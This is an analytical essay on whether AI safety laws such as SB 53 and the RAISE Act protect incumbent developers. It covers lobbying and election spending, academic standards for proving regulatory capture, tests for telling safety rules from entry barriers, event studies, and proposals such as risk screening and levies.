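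In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium on state AI rules. That same month, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that such a ban would hold the technology back. He may simply have disagreed with his employer. Wei and colleagues conclude that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which conflicts with the theory that incumbents secretly want strict rules.

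Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Those were record amounts for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia spent almost 24 times as much as it had a year earlier. For all of 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, Nvidia nearly $5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI about $3 million each. No total for 2026 exists yet because companies file their last report for the year in January 2027.

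These figures are a poorer guide to lobbying on AI rules than they seem. Meta also lobbies on children's safety and privacy, and Nvidia on chip exports. The reports list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took, so $3 million from Anthropic and $3 million from OpenAI are reported the same way even where the two disagree. The reports also leave out much of the companies' access to officials. Transformer notes that President Trump gave a call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang as one reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. That call had nothing to do with AI law, but few start-up founders could have had such a call with the president.

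### How industry influences rules

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, so the term can cover rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep rivals out. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked the experts what the industry wanted and which methods from a list it used.

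Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection because they had not yet sold their products successfully. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry were insignificant compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. A former congressional staffer came closest to Sacks's theory, suggesting that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them.

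The researchers interviewed seventeen experts, whom they chose partly for convenience, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. People outside the companies can only infer what the companies want. One of the reasons no longer holds, because the leading AI companies now sell a great deal and have a market to protect. The point about training runs still holds for frontier developers but does not help a start-up that adapts someone else's model.

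The experts were most concerned about agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can influence a rule before anyone drafts it by persuading officials to think about one danger, or one way of measuring it. Thirteen interviews covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten covered funding of academic research, and nine covered control of information that officials need but only the companies have.

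People also move between government and industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI company Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Dean Ball left government for OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, went to Anthropic. Officials with industry experience may write better rules, but companies can also reach former colleagues in government more easily.

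Wei and colleagues set aside private threats as less relevant in the United States. In October 2025, though, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to find out whether Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was funding its critics.

Yew and Judge argue that developers can also use their own safety work, a less obvious route, by presenting their tests as rigorous enough to make binding rules unnecessary and also as too new for legislators to rely on. Both arguments favour voluntary commitments. Their examples include OpenAI, which in 2023 urged the government to help develop the "nascent" science of risk evaluation, and Amodei, who in his letter on SB 1047 called the newness of that science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

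Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, and they base their argument on company documents, which can't show whether legislators were persuaded. The argument that the science was too new may also have been true. Amodei dropped it when circumstances changed, and by June 2026 he was asking for binding tests and said that legislators now knew which risks to target. If he had only wanted to delay regulation, he could have gone on calling the science immature.

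The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety is unusually open to capture. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, his reasons are the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms. He expects captured rules to enrich powerful companies unjustly, and he finds the existing proposals for preventing this inadequate or underdeveloped. His argument is a good reason to watch how legislators write the rules, but it concerns what could happen. Officials who depend on companies for expertise could also be talked into a weak rule as easily as into one that shuts out competitors.

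The companies' written comments to federal agencies allow a more direct check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used a language model to extract every source they cited, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than anyone else's.

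In their comments, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and over three times as many legal ones, which suggests that firms leave the legal argument to the associations. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

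The study counts citations but does not measure influence. Many of the proposals never became rules, so the researchers could not test whether officials followed the comments with more citations. They also point out that industry has great advantages outside the comment process, in the media, in lobbying and in congressional hearings. A company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite research in its comments.

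News coverage gives a different picture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 cases. The most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. News reports overrepresent whatever journalists find striking, so the count does not measure how often companies succeed. But that claim is an argument for fewer rules, which a company seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors would be unlikely to make.

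### The 2026 elections

The companies and their investors spent far more on the midterm elections than on registered lobbying. The largest industry committee was Leading the Future, whose main donors were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the first primaries in March, it had raised more than $50 million to support candidates it called "pro-AI", according to Transformer. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections.

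In February, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. The gift was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

Some of the apparent public support also came through paid advertising. Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with Leading the Future, advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build the list, or about a dollar a name. People who signed up through an advertisement can still be sincere, but a legislator who hears of half a million supporters may assume that more of them joined unprompted.

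Voters were less receptive than the donors had hoped. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI committees were changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. The best count of the results combines AI and cryptocurrency committees, which spent $250 million between them and are both funded by Andreessen Horowitz. The day after the vote, White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. In those races, the committees had spent $74.7 million (73%) on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

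The committees could still claim many victories, because most of the races they entered were for safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, dismisses these as races they were always going to win. That is fair if the question is whether the committees persuaded voters, but donating to a candidate who is sure to win may buy goodwill with someone who will vote on AI laws.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI committees lost their biggest bet of the general election and that most of the Republicans they backed were defeated. Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans lost across the country. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over AI data centres helped the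 Democrats, so an association with the industry may still have hurt some candidates. The money may not have been wasted, because a legislator who watched a committee spend millions against a colleague may be more cautious, whoever won.

Most of the money from AI companies and their investors went to committees that wanted fewer state rules. The main exception was Anthropic's $20 million, which is equally consistent with Sacks's accusation and with Anthropic's stated concern about safety.

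### What the accusers stand to gain

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because those accusations serve the accusers' interests. Their examples include Andreessen and his firm. By the standard Andreessen applied to AI safety campaigners, his firm is a bootlegger. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Cursor and Thinking Machines, the two start-ups Sacks used in July to illustrate the danger from Anthropic. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it does not speak only for small companies.

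Sacks held public office for more than a year while he made these accusations. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he had kept hundreds of technology investments, many in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. Because he could act on his view of Anthropic as an official, his interests mattered more than those of an investor writing on social media.

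Nvidia could lose chip sales if governments limited open models or the pace of development. In June 2025 Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023. Meta was publishing its own models at the time and hoped to weaken rivals that sold access to theirs.

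Small companies also lobby for their own interests. In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral, which publishes open models, lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest parts of the EU AI Act. Its supporters said the law would crush a European challenger. In February 2024, weeks after negotiators had settled the text, Microsoft announced that it had invested in Mistral, which meant that an exemption for the start-up could also help an incumbent. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled.

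None of this shows that the accusers are wrong. Suppose an investor would attack a rule 95 times in 100 if it harmed start-ups, and 85 times in 100 if it merely reduced the investor's profits. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the rule harmed start-ups should raise that estimate only to 53% after hearing the attack, so the attack is weak evidence of harm. Anthropic's support for disclosure laws is similarly weak evidence of its motives, because it would probably support them whether it cared about safety, wanted to slow its competitors or both. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a related point in 2023, noting that challengers were also asking the government to intervene.

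People's statements are stronger evidence when they run against their interests. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 53 but acknowledged that it contained thoughtful provisions for start-ups. His acknowledgment is better evidence about the law's effect than Amodei's assurance that it protects them. Ball, a critic of central AI regulation, conceded in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades. He added that large firms had often exploited existing rules instead. His concession, made before he joined OpenAI, weakened an argument that would have helped his case.

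### Opposing a strict rule to get a mild one

If most large developers fought a rule, legislators probably did not write it for them as a group, so their opposition to SB 1047 counts heavily against the charge that it protected incumbents. The bill could still have suited one company, but Anthropic had asked for changes that made the bill lighter for everyone.

A sceptic can reply that companies fight strict rules to get mild ones they can accept. The sequence of events fits this account. SB 53, which OpenAI accepted and Meta praised, followed the veto of SB 1047. New York then softened the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, a change Transformer reported under the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act", and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

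The reply is probably right about tactics. Companies usually accept the lightest rule they think they can get, and SB 53 requires little of the leading developers beyond the safety frameworks that most of them had already promised to publish. But mild rules are also easier for entrants to meet, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempt small developers from nearly everything. If the companies got a weak law in place of a strict one, the public may have lost some safety, but newcomers were not shut out. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared that outcome, which is the opposite of what Sacks describes.

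A mild rule could still help incumbents if it cost a rival more than it cost them. The staffer's theory about turning existing practices into law fits best when the rival is a large company that has done little on safety and would have to catch up. Meta and xAI were slower than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish detailed frameworks, so SB 53 may have cost them somewhat more. But people who say that regulation kills start-ups don't have companies like Meta and xAI in mind.

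The sceptic's argument is strongest on federal pre-emption, where a company could support a light national law because it would remove stricter state ones. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a deal with Senator Ted Cruz over the moratorium on state AI laws at the end of June 2025, then abandoned the deal about a day later. Andreessen Horowitz presents pre-emption as relief for small companies, and state laws on narrower uses of AI, such as hiring, do affect them. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place almost all their duties on large developers, so overriding those three would mainly relieve the incumbents.

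## Tests for telling a safety rule from an entry barrier

Lobbying records can show that a company wanted a rule, but not whether the public would be better off without it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard of proof that addresses both questions. Someone who alleges capture should first describe what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough for others to prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

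People who call a safety rule an entry barrier usually skip some of these tests. They most often cite the fact that somebody gained from the rule, but every regulation changes who earns what. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, wrote that a search for winners is therefore "virtually certain to succeed".

A revealing remark is not enough to show that a rule is an entry barrier, either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it could be made useful to the railways and would come to see things their way. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Jack Clark's remark that a crisis would give policymakers "air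 cover" is evidence of the same kind.

Carpenter and Moss also criticise Bartel and Thomas for inferring the purpose of workplace and pollution rules from a pattern in wages and profits. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which turned away new airlines for decades, probably comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find the proof that existing airlines caused this "elusive".

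SB 53 comes close to meeting the standard in a way Sacks did not have in mind. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens a rule, and they think this has become much more common than the kind that keeps out newcomers. Most of the industry had lobbied against SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes Newsom's veto of that bill to the industry's objections, although his own letter gave other reasons. To call this capture, a critic would still have to show that SB 1047 served the public better than SB 53 does, which would be an argument for a stricter law.

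### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one. Capture is weak if the rule does less good than it could but is still better than no rule. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they subtract the rule's costs and the loss caused by capture from its benefits. Capture is weak while the result stays above the smallest net benefit that would justify having a rule, and strong once it falls below that.

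Suppose a testing law prevents $500 million of expected damage a year and costs $100 million a year to run and obey. The largest developers then persuade legislators to add a redundant test, which costs $50 million a year and keeps out rivals whose competition would have saved customers $150 million a year. The law's net benefit is now 500 − 100 − 200, or $200 million a year, so the capture is weak if any net benefit above zero is enough to count as weak. Deleting the redundant test would gain the public $200 million a year, but repealing the whole law would lose it $200 million a year.

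If the missing rivals would have saved customers $450 million, the law would be worth −$100 million and the capture would be strong. Repealing the law would then be better than leaving it alone, but deleting only the test would be better still. People who discover capture tend to call for repeal right away, which makes sense only if nobody can remove the harmful part.

For AI, B is the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose a law costing $100 million a year lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by a tenth. Someone who puts that chance at 1% a year will value the law at $1 billion a year, and someone who puts it at 0.01% will value it at $10 million. They could agree on all the costs and all the facts about the lobbying and still disagree about whether the law serves the public. Engstrom (2013) argues more generally that any argument about capture depends on a view of the public interest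 and a difficult counterfactual. It therefore helps if people state their estimate of the danger before they look at who gains.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases. That is reasonable for a historian, but a legislator voting on a bill can't wait for such proof and doesn't need it, since a harmful clause should be removed regardless of who wanted it.

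### Six questions about a rule

A legislator can learn a good deal from a proposal's text and the evidence for it, without settling anyone's motives. The most obvious test is whether the rule binds the firms that propose it. If it doesn't, that is strong evidence of a barrier, particularly if the rule exempts products already on sale. If it does, that is only weak evidence of a safety rule, because a firm can gain from a cost that raises prices by more than it raises the firm's own costs. A more informative test is whether the backers would pay a larger share of their revenue than their rivals.

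One test is whether a rule's burden grows with risk. A burden that falls on everyone alike suggests an entry barrier. Legislators often use size as a stand-in for risk, but the two don't always match, as Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047. An exemption for small firms is good evidence that a rule won't shut them out, but it doesn't show that the rule covers the most dangerous models.

Evidence of the harm can take several forms, such as past accidents, tests of what models can do, or a well-argued forecast. Requiring past victims would rule out every measure against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Still, the rule's backers should be able to name something that would change their minds, such as a test that dangerous models fail and harmless ones pass. If they can't, that is some evidence that the rule is an entry barrier. They also need a separate reason to think the rule would reduce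 the harm, which they often neglect.

If a less restrictive rule would work as well, the extra restriction needs another explanation, and protection from competitors is an obvious candidate. Blunt restrictions can be expensive. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for violating privacy law. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of firms with low exposure, and that smaller firms suffered more. These firms used AI rather than developing it, so the study is evidence about the cost of losing a model, not about entry into the industry. American start-ups would face the same kind of cost if they lost access to Chinese open models.

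A rule looks more like an entry barrier if the largest developers write and revise its tests alone or in secret. Merely taking part is different. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that officials regulating a complex industry may have to rely on its knowledge, and that this can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. In August, Amodei compared good regulation to the courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. The comparison is fair for a regulator that publishes its standards, gives reasons and allows appeals, but not for the classified test in the June executive order.

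Finally, a rule that expires or comes up for regular review is less likely to outlive its purpose. Moss and Carpenter relay an argument by Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz that reviewing old rules makes capture more expensive, because firms have to keep investing in it. This seems right, but when rules expire automatically, the largest companies can afford to lobby at every renewal, while a start-up that relies on an exemption may have nobody to defend it.

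These questions don't have equal weight, so counting the answers would be a mistake. A rule can be worth having if there is strong evidence of the harm it addresses and no milder alternative, even if it does badly on all the other questions.

### What share prices can show

Investors have money at stake when a government announces a rule, so their reaction is one way to check who they expect to gain. Economists measure it with an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines a share's abnormal return as its actual return minus the return it would normally have earned. In the most common version, the normal return depends on the market as a whole:

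AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return that day, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. The researcher estimates α and β from a period before the event, for example 120 trading days. If α is 0.02%, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.22%. If it rises by 3.22%, the abnormal return is 2%, which is worth $1 billion to the owners of a $50 billion company.

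Researchers then add up the daily figures over the days around the event, because news can leak early or arrive after the market closes. They also need a comparison group. *The Price of Permission* (2026) compares firms that became eligible under two sets of stock index rules with similar firms that remained ineligible. A study of an AI law could likewise compare the developers the law covers with similar developers it exempts. If the covered incumbents' shares rose on news of a costly rule while smaller rivals' shares fell, investors would probably be expecting the rule to protect the incumbents.

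The results of an event study can depend heavily on which events the researcher picks. In 1980 American textile mills became subject to a limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) describes two event studies of the rule. Maloney and McCormick, using monthly returns for 14 textile firms, found that the firms gained. Hughes, Magat and Ricks, using daily returns and 17 events, found that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value. The abstract of their article, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, gives a more cautious account, in which no single event had a significant effect on share prices, the events together suggested that investors expected harm or no effect, and larger cotton firms had no advantage.

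Feroz and colleagues instead measured how much revenue textile and clothing firms earned from their assets and spending between 1974 and 1991. The surviving firms became more efficient after the rule took effect, which the researchers attribute mainly to new machinery. They also concluded that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the cost. But weak firms drop out of any declining industry, which makes the survivors look better, and the number of firms was falling both before and after the rule. Imports were also rising. After three studies, it is still hard to say how far the rule protected large mills.

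The closest thing to an event study of an AI rule is the International Monetary Fund's *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the European Commission's April 2021 proposal of the AI Act. Firms with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns when the proposal came out. Neither size nor lobbying explained the effect. These firms later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers were less established there.

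This is evidence that an AI rule can favour firms that already know the regulator. But the advantage came from experience in Europe, so a small European firm could have it when a large American one did not. Negotiators also added the Act's rules for general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal, so the study provides little evidence about frontier developers.

Nobody seems to have published an event study of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, and a good one would be difficult to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic was still preparing to go public a year later, and a newly listed company has no earlier prices from which to estimate α and β. Google, Microsoft and Meta are listed, but a gain of $1 billion would raise the value of a $3 trillion company by 0.03%, far too little to detect. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic,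 so their share prices would combine the law's effects on competing companies. The start-ups that a barrier would shut out have no share price.

The small number of listed frontier developers makes this worse. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% from day to day, its three-day total varies by about 3.5%, so a gain of 2% could easily be chance. Averaging over 25 unrelated companies would cut the variation to 0.7%, but there aren't 25 listed frontier developers, and the same AI news moves all their shares at once. MacKinlay warns that one or two firms can drive the results of a small study.

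One approach is to study the companies that buy from AI developers or sell to them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts listed firms by how closely their shares follow AI stocks and compares the groups around model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The same comparison around the passage of a law would show whether investors expected AI to become more or less valuable to the wider economy, but not whether a new developer could still enter the market.

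### Five constraints compared

The table applies the six questions to SB 53, the FAA-style testing regime that Amodei and Anthropic proposed, a general duty to pay for training data, limits on Chinese open-weight models, and an antitrust exemption that would let developers agree on their pace.

| Question | SB 53 | Aviation-style approval | Compulsory payment for training data | Limits on Chinese open-weight models | Antitrust exemption for pacing |
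|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind its backers? | Yes. Anthropic has the full duties. | Yes. Anthropic is above every threshold. | No. Rights holders ask for it and receive the money. | No. American closed models would be unaffected. | Only if they sign. An exemption permits an agreement and obliges nobody. |
| Does the burden grow with risk? | Partly. It follows computing power and revenue. | Mostly. Thresholds decide who is tested, and measured dangers decide what follows. | No. It follows the number of works and their price. | No. It follows the country of origin. | It depends whether the pact slows only the leaders or everyone. |
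| Is there evidence of the harm? | Yes for lost control and hacking, though few incidents must be reported. | Good for cyberattacks, thinner for biological weapons. | Disputed. The authors in *Kadrey* brought too little proof of lost sales. | Some for open weights in general, little for Chinese ones in particular. | Some for the danger, none that a private pact would reduce it. |
| Would a milder rule do as much? | Probably not. Little could go without ending disclosure. | Perhaps for most models, but not for one too dangerous to release. | Possibly. Revenue shares or collective licences cost entrants less. | Yes, against misuse. Equal tests would cover American models too. | Yes for sharing warnings. For speed, a public law would be safer. |
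| Who writes and revises the tests? | Developers write their own frameworks. Legislators revise the law. | An agency and outside evaluators, probably borrowing from the leading laboratories. | Owners set prices, unless a court or collecting society does. | Officials, sometimes without published findings. | The companies that join, unless government supervises them. |
| Does it expire or get reviewed? | California officials review the definitions every year. | Unsettled until there is a statute. | Hardly. Copyright lasts for decades, though licences expire. | Officials can lift the limits but need not review them. | Unsettled. Some proposals include a time limit. |
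| Overall | A safety rule and a very low barrier | A safety rule that could become a high barrier | Not a safety rule, and a barrier for mid-sized developers | Mainly a barrier, except in government systems | Useful for warnings, close to a cartel for speed |

SB 53 comes out best, partly because it requires so little. Both the aviation model and the limits on Chinese models could keep a product off the American market, and the aviation model would probably cost the industry more. But it would apply to Anthropic's own models, and its tests would measure the dangers its backers cite. A limit based on origin would stop a harmless Chinese model while letting through a dangerous American open one.

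Officials could strengthen the case for such limits by showing that Chinese models carry a danger that tests can't find, such as a well-hidden backdoor. Without such evidence, Just Security calls safety concerns that apply only to Chinese models "a smokescreen for protectionism". It also points out that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models for screening before public release. This is a precedent for testing foreign models before they enter a market, but the tests themselves are a poor example to follow because they cover political content as well as safety.

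Requiring developers to pay for training data does badly in the table partly because the questions were written for safety rules. Backers of the requirement want fairness to authors, which is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. The rule should be judged by weighing the gain to authors against the loss of competition, and a revenue share would give authors something at a much lower cost to entrants. The rule isn't suspect just because authors and publishers would receive the money, since most of them don't compete with AI developers, although Thomson Reuters and the record companies do.

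Whether the antitrust exemption counts as a safety rule or an entry barrier depends on what Congress exempts. An exemption that let companies share warnings would pass nearly every test, but one that let them agree to limit how fast they develop AI would fail several. Unlike most rules, an exemption imposes nothing by itself, so nobody can judge its burden until the companies have written their agreement, and by then the agreement may be lawful.

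### Where the tests mislead

A rule can be useful and still protect incumbents. The cotton dust rule addressed a real lung disease, and it may also have cost small mills more than large ones. A reader can use the questions to identify the part of a rule that protects incumbents, but not to decide how much safety is worth how much competition. That decision requires estimates of B, K and C, which will be rough for AI for a long time.

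A well-drafted rule can also be poorly enforced. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees affected how strict inspectors were, beyond the industry's own influence, and that inspectors were stricter after well-publicised disasters. Similarly, if officials enforced an AI law against a company the administration dislikes and ignored its competitor, the law would protect the competitor even though its text is neutral. A sound rule can also go unenforced against everyone, as when FINRA failed to use its own label for high-risk brokers and so restrained nobody.

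If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a $139 million training run will cost about $23 million after five years, and a compulsory audit that still costs $2 million will rise from 1.4% of the training cost to about 8.6%. Extending Illinois's audits to smaller developers would create this problem.

Dean Ball made a similar prediction in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, where he also estimated that AI algorithms improve by around 400% a year. Models trained with a fixed amount of computing therefore get cheaper and more capable over time. So a small company just above the line will be less able to pay for tests than today's developers, even though its model may need them more. Ball would apply the rules to companies instead of models, which would spare newcomers but miss one with a dangerous model.

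Backers can also draft a proposal to pass the tests. An incumbent could propose a size exemption with a cutoff just below its most serious challenger, or a review by a panel of its former employees. A good defence is to check which companies fall just above each cutoff, which takes only a list of companies and their revenues.

### Changes that lower the barrier

Many of these problems come from using one threshold to decide both which models need testing and who pays. Legislators could instead use a cheap screening test to identify models with dangerous abilities, whoever made them, and fund the full tests with a levy on large developers. If the levy were 0.05% of AI revenue above $500 million, a company with $510 million in AI revenue would pay $5,000 and one with $65 billion would pay about $32 million, enough for 16 full tests at $2 million each. A start-up would face full testing only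 if screening found dangerous abilities in its model, and it would not pay for the tests. Large companies would object, with some justification, to paying for their rivals' tests, but they would also be safer from an accident that damaged the whole industry.

Deadlines would help with delay. If the regulator missed a 30-day limit, the developer could release its model to a restricted group of customers while the review continued. This is better than an open-ended wait or automatic approval, which would reward a developer for submitting a confusing application. Approval should also cover the model and not the company.

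Regulators could publish what they test for, along with practice tests, and keep only the actual questions secret. Developers could then prepare without learning the answers. Regulators should also accept kinds of evidence that the leading laboratories don't use.

Newcomers need someone to speak for them while officials write the tests, because companies that don't exist yet can't lobby. Moss and Carpenter describe several ways to resist industry influence, including consumer representatives, independent experts and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's own plans. An AI agency could assign one official to argue for future entrants. The official would have to guess what entrants need, but could at least ask for figures on waiting times, refusals and first-time applicants, broken down by company size. If no new developer had applied in two years, the agency would have to find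 out why.

Another option is to let certifiers compete. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A start-up could then choose a certifier that suits its methods. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. If certification were expensive, the legal protection would go mainly to large companies.

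Paying private regulators for each unsafe company they catch can discourage them from testing well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which each private regulator either invests in good tests or does almost nothing. AI companies see what the regulator has chosen and, in the cases of most interest, behave safely only if its tests are good. Suppose that good tests cost the regulator 1 unit per company and the government pays 3 units for each unsafe company the regulator catches. If the regulator invests in good tests, every company behaves safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit per company. If it does almost nothing, it also catches nobody but loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies stop behaving safely.

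Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators for every company they oversee, except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. With a payment of 3 units, a good regulator earns 2 per company and an idle one earns nothing. The scheme works only if the government can discover what the regulators missed, so the government still needs its own testers. If the payments are too generous, regulators may also slow down companies whose models pose little risk.

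Even an antitrust exemption that covers only shared warnings and is open to any qualified developer would need an end date. Congress could set it to expire after two or three years unless renewed.
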